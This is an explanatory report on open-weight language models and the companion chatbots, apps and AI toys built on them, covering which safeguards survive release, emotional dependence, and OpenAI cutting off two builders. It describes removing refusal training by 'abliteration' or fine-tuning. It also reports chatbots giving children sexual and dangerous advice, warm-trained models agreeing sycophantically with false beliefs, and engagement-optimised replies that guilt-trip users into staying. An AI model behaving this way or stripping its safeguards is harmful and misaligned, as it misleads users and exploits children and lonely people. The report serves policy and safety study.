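# Open-weight models and the safety of unmoderated chatbot products built on them

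## Open-weight models and the chatbot products built on them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A chatbot is a language model that people use through a chat window. Language models write text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word. Some chatbots for friendship, romance or role-play run on a model that the chatbot's company did not train. The organisation that trained and released the original model is its developer, and a third party that makes a chatbot from it is a builder. A builder can download an open-weight model and use it without contacting the developer.

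A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. The NPR reporter Huo Jingnan, in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. A model with nine billion parameters is in practice a file of nine billion numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computer memory can run the model offline, copy it, and change the numbers. The developer cannot see what people type into it or recall the copies.

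The developer of a closed model does not release its weights. Users send messages to servers run by the developer or a licensed partner and receive replies. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini work this way. Because every message passes through those servers, the operator can filter messages, suspend accounts or quickly replace the model.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight", though many writers use them interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires an account of the training data as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied this account. Fuller releases do exist. A Swiss public consortium, for example, published the weights, data and training code of its national model. The difference matters less for chatbot safety than it might seem, because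 the weights alone are enough to run and retrain a model.

### From model to product

In the main training run, the developer trains the model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its weights until it predicts that text well. The resulting base model will continue almost any text in kind, whether a recipe or a threat. Most developers then add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. WYSU reported that trained models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some innocent ones, and that rewording a request as a poem can be enough to change the answer. The developer then releases the weights, typically on a hosting site such as Hugging Face.

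The builder then decides whether to fine-tune, merge or compress the model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as thousands of in-character conversations. Merging combines the weights of two or more fine-tuned versions of the same model into one model, which requires no new training. Compression stores each weight less precisely so that the file fits on smaller hardware. Nine billion weights take up 18 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 9 at 8 bits and 4.5 at 4 bits, with some loss of quality as precision falls. But Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion weights and needs some 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits. Builders can instead start with a model that needs less memory. *Gemma3NPC*, a role-play model for video-game characters, is built on Google's Gemma 3n, which has eight billion weights but the memory footprint of a model half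 that size.

The remaining stages do not change the weights. Persona instructions are text, usually hidden from the user, that the builder puts before every conversation to give the chatbot a name, a history and a way of speaking. The interface is everything the user sees and hears, including the chat window, avatar, voice, notifications and shop. The last stage is moderation, which may include a guard model (a separate classifier that labels messages or replies as safe or unsafe), age checks, limits on session length and human reviewers.

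The little-known model Chen-9B shows how these stages combine and how easily one can be skipped. According to Featherless AI's *Chen-9B* (2026), a page on a commercial hosting service, the model began as the base version of Qwen 3.5, an open model from Alibaba. A third party fine-tuned it on conversations from Character.AI, a service where users create and share chatbot personas, to imitate that service's older style. Featherless offers it in 8-bit form. Because Chen-9B was built from a base model, it missed whatever refusal training Alibaba gives its finished chat models, and whether it declines a request depends largely on the examples its maker chose. Whoever uses the model next decides on the persona, interface and moderation.

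### Four kinds of product

Some companies run an open model on servers they own or rent and sell access through an app. Character.AI is the best-known example. In 2025 its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told Wired that the company had moved away from building its own models and relied more than ever on open ones such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, as Futurism reported. Such a company sees every message and can filter any of them, so if it has no filter, that is its own decision and not a result of the weights being open. On October 12, Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy in order to sell itself and that the platform was still running. In early December it reported, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, that a buyer had won the auction for the platform, subject to court approval.

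Other services let users pick among models. OpenRouter, for example, sends each request to the model the user selects from more than 300, run by over 60 providers. Most of its customers are software builders, but it also has a chat page. According to *Demand for LLMs* (2025), that page handled about 13.4 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) in one week of April 2025. Control over safeguards is split on such platforms because the provider runs the model, the platform decides which models to list, and the user can switch to a more permissive one with a click.

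A self-hosted chatbot runs on a person's own or rented hardware, so no outside provider sees the conversations. A person can build one by downloading Chen-9B to a home computer with a good graphics card, writing a persona and connecting a free chat program. Because the builder is also the user, any moderation is self-imposed.

The last group of apps runs on closed models. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the platforms people use for romantic relationships with AI, alongside dedicated companion apps such as Replika. OpenAI trains the model, runs the servers and designs the app. An independent builder can also pay for access to a closed model and add a persona, but the model's developer still handles every message and can cut off the builder's access.

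### What "unmoderated" means

The term "unmoderated" is of little use unless it is clear which safeguards are missing, because chatbot products that lack different safeguards fail in different ways. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as refusal training. Others are separate from the model, such as filters on messages and replies. Safeguards can also apply to accounts and sessions, such as an age check or a referral to a crisis line.

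If a developer puts a Llama model online exactly as Meta released it, with no filter, the chatbot is unmoderated. It will still refuse many requests because the released weights reflect Meta's refusal training, but nobody will catch the harmful replies it does give or notice that a user has come back in distress every night for a week.

An uncensored model is one that never had refusal training or had it deliberately removed. One popular method of removal, "abliteration", changes the weights so that the model loses its ability to refuse. WYSU reported that a free program called Heretic automates the process and can finish in a few minutes, and that Hugging Face already listed thousands of the resulting models. "Uncensored" describes the model rather than the product built on it, so a moderated product can still use an uncensored model. For example, a builder might choose one to allow adult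 role-play, and then run a guard model to block sexual content about children or encouragement of suicide.

The guardrail gap is the difference between the safeguards a model's developer provided or recommended and those working in the finished product. Open weights make a wide gap possible because the product's builder decides whether to keep the refusal training and install the recommended filter, and nobody can compel them to do either.

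### Emotional dependence and its neighbours

A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for emotional needs, find it hard to reduce that reliance, and continue despite harm. Much of what people call dependence does not meet this definition.

Attachment is the concept closest to dependence. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) summarises a survey of US adults who use the internet, in which 27% had significant social or emotional interactions with models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A third of that group considered the chatbot a friend, and some would be unhappy to lose it. Such unhappiness is a sign of attachment. It would point to dependence if the person had tried and failed to cut back while sleep, work or other relationships suffered.

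Heavy use describes only how much time someone spends on a chatbot. *Character.AI破产启示录*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Character.AI's users spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the service (杨, 2026). Someone writing a long fantasy story with a character may well spend longer than that and still stop without difficulty when exams come round.

A single reply can contain harmful content, so a chatbot that encourages self-harm can do damage in its first conversation with a user, before any attachment forms. Dependence can also develop without harmful content, through months of kind messages that a filter would have no reason to block. Someone would need to follow the same user over time to detect this dependence, and no outside party has the records to do that when the chatbot is self-hosted.

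In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 39% of US users of language models felt they were growing overly dependent on them for answers. This figure concerns reliance on chatbots for thinking and is not a rate of emotional dependence.

### How capable the open models are, and how many people use companions

In late 2026 the best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day a publicly available closed model matched each major open model's score on a common index of ability. On December 3 the open leader was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now led with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla, using other measures, puts the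 usual lag at about four months. Developers may also have stronger unreleased models.

A lag of three or four months probably matters little for companion chatbots, which don't need to solve the hardest math or programming problems. Hardware is a bigger constraint, at least for people who run models themselves. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top score on a leading index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below it.

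Role-play is already a major use of open models. In *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found that it made up about 52% of the text that open models processed on OpenRouter in mid-to-late 2025. They suggest that open models attract this use because content filters constrain them less. That is plausible, but their data cannot show it. They worked from category labels on a small sample of requests, without seeing any conversations, and the "roleplay" label covered games and adult material as well as companionship. Price could also explain part of the preference. Closed models still handled 42% of role-play traffic late in 2025, down from roughly 70% in May.

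The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025, according to a count cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). Few users pay. 杨 reported that Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users but only about 139,000 subscribers, or under 0.7%.

Estimates of how many people use AI as a companion depend on who is asked and what counts as companionship. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, which Rauh and colleagues cite, 72% had tried an AI companion at least once, but only 33% used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or role-play. The lower figure matches Gallup's and is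 a better guide to companionship in the ordinary sense.

These surveys do not show how much of this use runs on open models. The general assistants that Elon University names as examples are mostly closed, so a good deal of AI companionship takes place on products whose weights are not available to download. Self-hosted conversations are almost entirely uncounted. Aubakirova and colleagues note that the models people most often run themselves are small ones, where no central service records the conversations, and no survey or traffic log cited here estimates how many of those people are talking to a companion.

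## Which safeguards remain after a model's weights are released

When a developer releases a model's weights, only the safeguards trained into the model go with them. The others are software, text, records or staff, and whoever runs the model has to supply them again. In the table, "operator" means whoever runs the finished chatbot, whether the developer, a builder or a self-hosting user.

| Safeguard | Who can apply it | Does it travel with the weights? | How someone can undo it |
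|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developer; a builder can add more | Yes | Further training weakens or removes it, sometimes by accident |
| Default instructions | Operator | No, though the download may include a suggested text | Operator edits or deletes the text |
| Input and output filters | Operator; also the developer, if the model is closed | No, though a developer may offer a guard model separately | Operator leaves them out |
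| Session limits | Operator | No | Operator lifts them; a user opens a second account |
| Account monitoring | Operator, for its users; a closed model's developer, for its business customers | No | Operator stops looking; a user moves to self-hosting |
| Age checks | Operator or app store | No | Operator omits them; a child lies |
| Crisis referral | Developer, through training; operator, through a separate detector | Only the trained part | Further training or persona instructions override it; operator drops the detector |
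| Updates | Whoever controls the running copy | No; a new release leaves old copies as they were | Operator keeps the old version |
| Cutting off a customer | Developer of a closed model, or a hosting company | No | Builder switches to another model or opens a new account |

### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Refusal training is the main protection a builder gets without extra work, but anyone who holds the weights can easily remove it. Fine-tuning can also weaken it by accident. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite experiments in which fine-tuning with no harmful purpose made models that were fairly safe when released behave harmfully. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

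Dangerous knowledge is somewhat easier to control. If a developer leaves whole fields of science out of the training text, there is little for anyone to recover from the finished model, and Casper and colleagues judge that such gaps last better under later training. Filtering out toxic text does not seem to be as durable. Filtering is therefore less useful against the harms of companion chatbots, which require no special knowledge. A model that can write affectionate messages can also write messages that make a user feel guilty for going to bed.

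Most closed models come with some filtering when builders use them through an API, which connects a builder's software to the developer's servers. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) write in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that a builder using an open model must instead choose a filter, connect it and keep it working, with tools that often duplicate one another or don't fit together. Casper and colleagues add that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable an external filter. This applies to users who host the model themselves, but customers of a companion app have no such access and cannot switch off a filter that the builder runs on its own server.

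Developers can train models to refer distressed users to a helpline, so this safeguard is partly in the weights. It can also misfire. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a crisis message about self-harm. Nobody could find out who made the toy, so there was no one to correct the problem.

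Once a model's weights are released, its developer can no longer update the copies that other people run. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. As Casper and colleagues point out, it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. But OpenAI's control of the running model also allowed the faulty update to reach users in the first place. A builder with its own copy of an open model can test one version and keep using it, which François and colleagues count as a safety advantage, though the builder also keeps that version's faults until it addresses them.

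Session limits, age checks and account monitoring rely on a clock, user identities and stored records, which the company running the app controls. Developers who pay to use a closed model therefore don't get these safeguards with it either. For example, a break reminder in ChatGPT doesn't help a child talking to a teddy bear that uses the same model.

### Why emotional dependence is harder to catch than a harmful request

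A single message is often enough for a filter to detect instructions for making a weapon. Dependence on a chatbot is harder to detect this way, because a user might write "Goodnight, I'll miss you" on both day one and day forty. Only someone with a record of the days in between could learn that the user has stopped seeing friends.

Some of the behaviour that feeds dependence shows up in single messages. The U.S. Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested AI toys in 2025 and found that two of them sometimes discouraged testers from leaving (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A developer could train a model not to do this, and a builder could write a filter for it, but a filter designed for sex, violence and self-harm would not catch a plea for one more game. Common Sense Media (2026), a US group that rates media for children, argues more broadly that AI toys are designed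 to create emotional attachment, using bonding mechanisms that can lead to dependency. If that is right, blocking the worst messages would leave most of the attachment in place.

Suppose a man moves to a new city for work and starts talking to a chatbot for half an hour each evening. By the third week, he is telling it about his day as soon as he gets home. In the fourth, he turns down a colleague's dinner invitation so he can talk to it. In the fifth, he decides to stop for a weekend but lasts only one evening. By the sixth, he is staying up until 2 a.m. most nights and arriving late for work. The chatbot's replies have been kind throughout, and he has never mentioned suicide or asked for anything forbidden.

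If he uses the app of a closed model's developer, that company may have nearly all the information it needs to notice a problem, including six weeks of timestamps from one account and the message in which he admits that he couldn't stay away. It could suggest a break, show him how many hours he has spent, or change how the model responds to him. It could also misjudge him, since a novelist who drafts dialogue until two every morning would leave a similar record.

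When a lonely man uses a companion app whose builder rents the model from its developer, the builder has his account and his history. The developer receives each message, along with any earlier conversation the builder sends as context, but everything arrives under the builder's account, mixed with messages from the builder's other customers. Unless the builder attaches an identifier for each user, the developer can't easily tell that messages sent on different days came from the same man. The developer's filters check each request, and each looks like a friendly chat. Only the builder is well placed to see a pattern across his conversations, and the builder may earn more the longer he keeps using the app.

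If the builder had used an open model instead, the developer's filters would be gone, and the developer could not cut off the builder's access. Losing the filters could be serious for a user who asks how to hurt himself, but it would change little for this man because they weren't detecting anything in his case.

When the user hosts the model himself, the six weeks of conversations are in a file on his own computer, if he saves them at all. The developer does not know he exists, no company can suggest a break, and he has no monthly bill to make him reconsider. The remaining safeguards are whatever replies the model's training produces, his own judgement, and the colleague who notices that he keeps saying no.

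When a user moves from the developer's own app to one that someone else built on the model, most of the ability to notice dependence is lost unless the builder checks for it. The rest is lost when users run the model on their own computers. Open weights matter mainly at this last step, because they make self-hosting possible. Even where a company has records, such as hours of use, they protect users only if the company reviews them.

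Intervening in users' dependence on a model can also hurt them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users who described the old model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist protested under the tag #keep4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash was severe enough that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, before announcing that API access would end in February 2026. The paper interprets the protest as grief over losing something users were attached to. As the retirement approached, people with AI partners began looking for other services, PC Gamer reported in *People with AI partners are looking for a new home*. No developer can take a downloaded model away from its user. This protects dependent users from a sudden loss, but it also removes one of the few ways an outsider could intervene.

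### Two builders that OpenAI cut off

A developer that can't see users becoming dependent on a chatbot might still deter careless builders by threatening to cut off their access to its model. OpenAI has twice cut off a builder whose chatbot caused public alarm, with different results.

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, created Project December in 2020 using GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. It offered a warm companion character called Samantha and let users write their own characters. One user, Joshua Barbeau, wrote a character that imitated his dead fiancée and talked to it for a few months. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead*, he felt it eased his grief, and he stopped because of a limit in Rohrer's service.

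A newspaper story about Barbeau brought Project December wide attention in 2021, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. OpenAI replied that he would have to stop users from making their own characters, add a filter for sensitive topics, and install a tool to monitor conversations for toxic language. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reported that Rohrer refused, arguing that nothing is more private than a conversation with no other person in it. OpenAI began to withdraw his access to GPT-3 that September. Rohrer's chatbot Samantha ran for a while on weaker, less convincing models before he shut it down. Project December later returned as a paid service for simulating the dead, and the 2024 documentary *Eternal You* followed some of its users.

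None of OpenAI's conditions addressed dependence directly. The ban on custom characters would have prevented Barbeau's imitation, but his months of affectionate conversation would probably have passed both the filter and the monitoring tool. Rohrer's own limit was the closest thing to a safeguard against prolonged use, and he was trying to get more capacity so that more people could use the service.

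The other builder, FoloToy, is a Singapore company that sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma. Customers could use a web portal to choose which model the bear ran on, and the default was GPT-4o. PIRG's research arm tested the bear for U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025). On GPT-4o, Kumma explained sexual fetishes in detail and once asked its supposed child user which would be the most fun to explore. On a model from the French company Mistral, it gave tips on finding knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light the matches (Landymore, *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*). The GPT-4o conversations passed through OpenAI's servers, so whatever filtering OpenAI applied there did not stop them.

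OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy in mid-November 2025 for violating its policies. FoloToy briefly stopped selling its AI toys, spent what it called a full week on review and testing, and then put them back on sale.

Reports conflict on what the bear ran on after that. Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1 among the options in the portal. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* reported that FoloToy's website advertised GPT-4o. An AFP report on eNCA, *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, said the site named Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Gizmodo and Landymore both inferred that OpenAI had lifted FoloToy's suspension, but neither company answered when Landymore asked.

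FoloToy's bear is back on sale, but it is uncertain whether the bear is using OpenAI's models again. Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that in March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, while FoloToy was still claiming to offer GPT-5.1. The article considers several explanations: FoloToy was lying, it had opened a new account under another name, or it was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI would not clarify.

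Losing access to a model hurts a builder only to the extent that the next-best model is worse. In 2021 the next-best model was much worse, and Samantha lost much of what had made it convincing. By 2025 FoloToy already had Mistral as an option, and since then the best open models have come within a few months of the best closed ones. Open weights weaken the threat of a cut-off because nobody can revoke a copy the builder already has. Competing hosted services weaken it too. If FoloToy did move to Coze, it switched to another company's hosted service, which it could have done even if no developer had ever released weights.

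In both cases, OpenAI acted after outsiders had drawn attention to the product. Two cases can't show how often the company catches a builder through its own monitoring, particularly since the press might never report a quiet suspension.

### What licences and usage policies require

Many open models come with licences that require almost nothing for safety. Among the Chinese models released in July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models used the Apache 2.0 licence, Z.ai's used the MIT licence, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 used a modified MIT licence, as the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that require a builder to keep the copyright notices and accept the software without a warranty. Neither has terms about children, self-harm or how long people may talk to the product.

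Some developers write their own licence terms. The weights of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, for example, are available under a custom licence, according to *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). Custom terms need not cover safety, but some of Meta's do. The acceptable use policy in its 2025 licence for Llama 4 forbids using the model to promote suicide or self-harm and requires builders to tell users about known dangers of their product, but it has no rule on emotional dependence.

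Deployment guides give more practical advice, but builders can usually ignore it. OpenAI warned in its gpt-oss documentation that builders may need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. The weights are released under the Apache 2.0 license, which does not require anyone to follow that warning. François and colleagues urge builders to consult safety benchmarks before choosing a model. They also observe that where regulation is unsettled, companies often install safeguards because they fear for their reputations. That fear has little effect on a toymaker nobody can identify.

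To enforce an open model's licence, the developer has to discover the breach without seeing any of the traffic. It can then complain or sue, but it cannot cut off access to the model. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many hands and several jurisdictions, making it harder to establish who is accountable. A later section covers how often builders break licence terms.

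Developers of closed models have stricter rules and better means of enforcing them, but they don't always use those means. For *Not for Kids. Found in Toys* (March 2026), PIRG went through the sign-up process for builders at five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms in under 15 minutes each.

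The age limits in these companies' own apps did not carry over to products built on their models. According to Landymore's account of the report, OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar under-13s from their chatbots and Anthropic bars under-18s, but OpenAI let several toymakers use its models in children's products and made them responsible for keeping minors safe. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG found more than 20 toys using OpenAI's technology. Google forbids builders from using its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys advertised as running on Gemini. OpenAI replied that its policies apply to every builder using its API, that it runs classifiers to protect minors, and that it acts against violators.

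Shops can enforce their own standards without knowing which model a product uses. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Amazon began removing many AI toys and introduced strict checks for future ones. Such controls work equally well on toys with open and closed models, but they don't affect a chatbot that someone downloads and runs at home.

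## Experiments on how further training changes a model's behaviour

Builders of companion chatbots usually want a model that follows instructions, sounds affectionate and keeps people interested. None of these aims is malicious, but training a model for any of them can also change its behaviour in ways the builder didn't intend. Several experiments have compared the same model with and without such training.

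### How harmless training weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported an early experiment on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small Meta model with extensive refusal training. They trained it further on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and helpful answers, using Meta's recommended settings for one pass through the data. Before and after this training, they gave the model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The share of replies graded 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on Dolly, another harmless collection, raised it from 0.6% to 12.1%.

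Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may forget some of its earlier safety training as new training overwrites it, or helpfulness and caution may conflict, so that more practice at being helpful makes the model less cautious. Refusals weakened more when each training step changed the weights by a larger amount, so a careless builder can do more damage than a careful one with the same data. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, though these are not the requests that matter most for a companion chatbot.

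Newer models have the same weakness. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. To imitate a well-meaning builder, they trained each model on 1,350 examples from BookCorpus, a collection of text from books, with no harmful examples mixed in.

The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1. A judge model reads each reply to a harmful request and scores refusals as 0. It gives any other reply two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is, then averages them and rescales the average to the 0-to-1 range. For example, a reply rated 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness would score 0.75.

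A model that has lost most of its abilities may stop refusing harmful requests but be of little use to anyone who wants to do harm. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted a training run only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, fell by no more than 10% of its starting value. Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts at about 45%, so it could fall to about 40.5%. Without this limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that appeared most harmful was one whose score had dropped from 59% to 18%.

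After harmless training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. The 0.35 is close to a worst case, because Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each type of training and reported the most harmful one within the limit. A builder who chooses settings for good dialogue would probably do less damage, but would have to test refusals again to know how much.

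Some models refuse few requests even before further training. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 at that stage, well above Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score after further training on harmless data. A builder's choice of model can therefore matter more than any accidental loss of refusals during further training.

### Training a model to be warm

In their Nature paper *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied the effects of making models warmer, a change that almost every companion builder would want. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in the voice of a close, supportive friend, but instructed it not to change the facts. They then trained GPT-4o and four open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the rewritten conversations.

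The researchers tested the original and warm versions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the subject. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, in medicine. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which are above the average for every subject and presumably describe the worst combinations of model and message.

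The gap widened to 11.9 points when the question included a sentence about the user feeling down. Expressions of anger, happiness or closeness to the chatbot made no clear difference. The gap shrank to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration or deference towards the model.

The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* also found that warm models were more prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. When a question included a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In the paper's illustration, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects them, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees. The warm models could also mislead users who had stated no belief. When asked whether vegetarian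 food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, a warm Llama model replied that it was glad the user had asked and that many such foods can contain it.

To test whether any fine-tuning would cause these errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better. Warm replies were also shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm versions scored about the same as the originals, so a builder who ran only those tests would usually miss the problem. The exception was the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

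The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, unlike the models trained on Alpaca or BookCorpus. The training data may explain this. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled equally from six types of conversation, one of which was refusals, partly to avoid teaching the models to stop refusing. They didn't test what would happen without those examples, so this explanation is a guess, but including some refusals is an easy precaution for a builder.

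Persona instructions can have a similar effect without further training. When Ibrahim and colleagues told three of the models to be warm, accuracy fell less than it had with training, and less consistently. But when the question included a false belief, the fall reached 14 points for the Qwen model and 12 for the larger Llama.

*Emergent sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is a partial replication that supports the general finding but casts some doubt on the result for false beliefs. Its author trained warm and cold versions of a model, plus a control version on unaltered replies. Another model then played a user who became steadily more deluded over ten messages. The warm version went along with the delusions more than the control did, and the cold version less. However, the test used only nine scripts, and on reading the transcripts the author found the warm and control versions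 "more similar than different".

The same author struggled to reproduce the original test of false beliefs. Adding a wrong answer to the question improved the model's reply about as often as it worsened it. Some of the questions also seemed poor. One was what happens when you open an umbrella indoors, and a reply that mentions the superstition about bad luck can be marked wrong for omitting that something might get knocked over. The author did not have the original code or data, so the fault may lie in the replication.

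It is also unclear how far the Nature result applies to companion apps. Their users may rarely express sadness and a false belief while asking a factual question. But companion builders may train on far more intimate conversations than the study used, and Ibrahim and colleagues found early evidence that warm models also agree too readily when people ask for personal advice. Ibrahim told PsyPost, in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, that people should not conclude that warmth is bad. The cause may be that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and models learn both habits from their writing. If so, training on examples of kind disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies, might help, though the study did not test this.

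### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

A builder can also optimise a model directly for how long people stay. Chai Research tried this on its live service, a companion app that a later section discusses in connection with a user's death. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) began with GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights and no refusal training. They fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because they had found that ordinary conversation data made its replies bland.

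They then used the app's logs to train a reward model, a much smaller model that predicts how users will react to a reply. In the simplest version, a reply counted as a success if the user sent another message and a failure if the user left. The reward for a reply is therefore the estimated probability that the user will continue, given the recent conversation. Each time a user writes, GPT-J drafts four replies, and the app sends the one the reward model scores highest. GPT-J's own weights do not change.

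Another version of the reward model predicted whether the user would not press the button that requests a different reply. A combined version predicted whether the user would both continue the conversation and not press the button. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those of a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
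|---|---|---|
| User sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a gain of 30% would raise that to 13%. In shorter tests, Chai lengthened conversations by up to 70%. The paper's abstract links that figure to the 30% gain in retention, but the reward model that produced the gain made conversations only 16.8% longer, so lengthening conversations is evidently a different goal from retaining users. The paper is also unfinished, with an "X" in place of some results, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

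Chai did not measure whether users were happier, lonelier or more dependent, or report whether its reward models preferred any particular kind of reply. Longer conversations might simply have been more fun. But an invented example shows how the method could go wrong. Suppose a user writes at 11:40 p.m. that she should go to bed because she has work in the morning. The chatbot drafts four replies, and the reward models give these probabilities:

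| Draft reply | She sends another message | She doesn't ask for a different reply | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes her good night and good luck at work | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Says good night and asks to hear about work tomorrow | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Offers to tell her a secret before she goes | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Says it feels abandoned whenever she leaves | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The last column is the product of the other two, which assumes for simplicity that they are independent. An app that ranks replies by the chance of another message sends the guilt trip, although nobody at the company wrote it or asked for it. An app that ranks by both predictions sends the cliffhanger, which may also keep her up. The app sends the plain good night only if it ranks replies solely by the prediction of whether she will ask for a different one.

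The last reply before a user leaves is always labelled as a failure in the logs, and a friendly goodbye is very often the last reply. A reward model trained on these labels will tend to give goodbyes low scores, regardless of how much they help the user.

The chatbot can send a clinging reply only if one is among the drafts. If 5% of drafts were clinging, a set of four would include at least one about 19% of the time, and a set of 16 about 56%. Chai found that increasing the number of drafts from four to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but it stayed with four because extra drafts cost money and slow the chatbot down. As computing gets cheaper, builders have less reason to stop at four.

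Chai's results give a builder one commercial reason to let users say goodbye. The reward model that ignored whether users continued the conversation raised 30-day retention by about twice as much as the one that predicted only whether they would continue. Combining the two raised retention even more, so a company interested only in retention would probably choose the combined version.

### Training on users' approval

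Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A company could collect such ratings from its users for free, but in the experiment other language models simulated the users.

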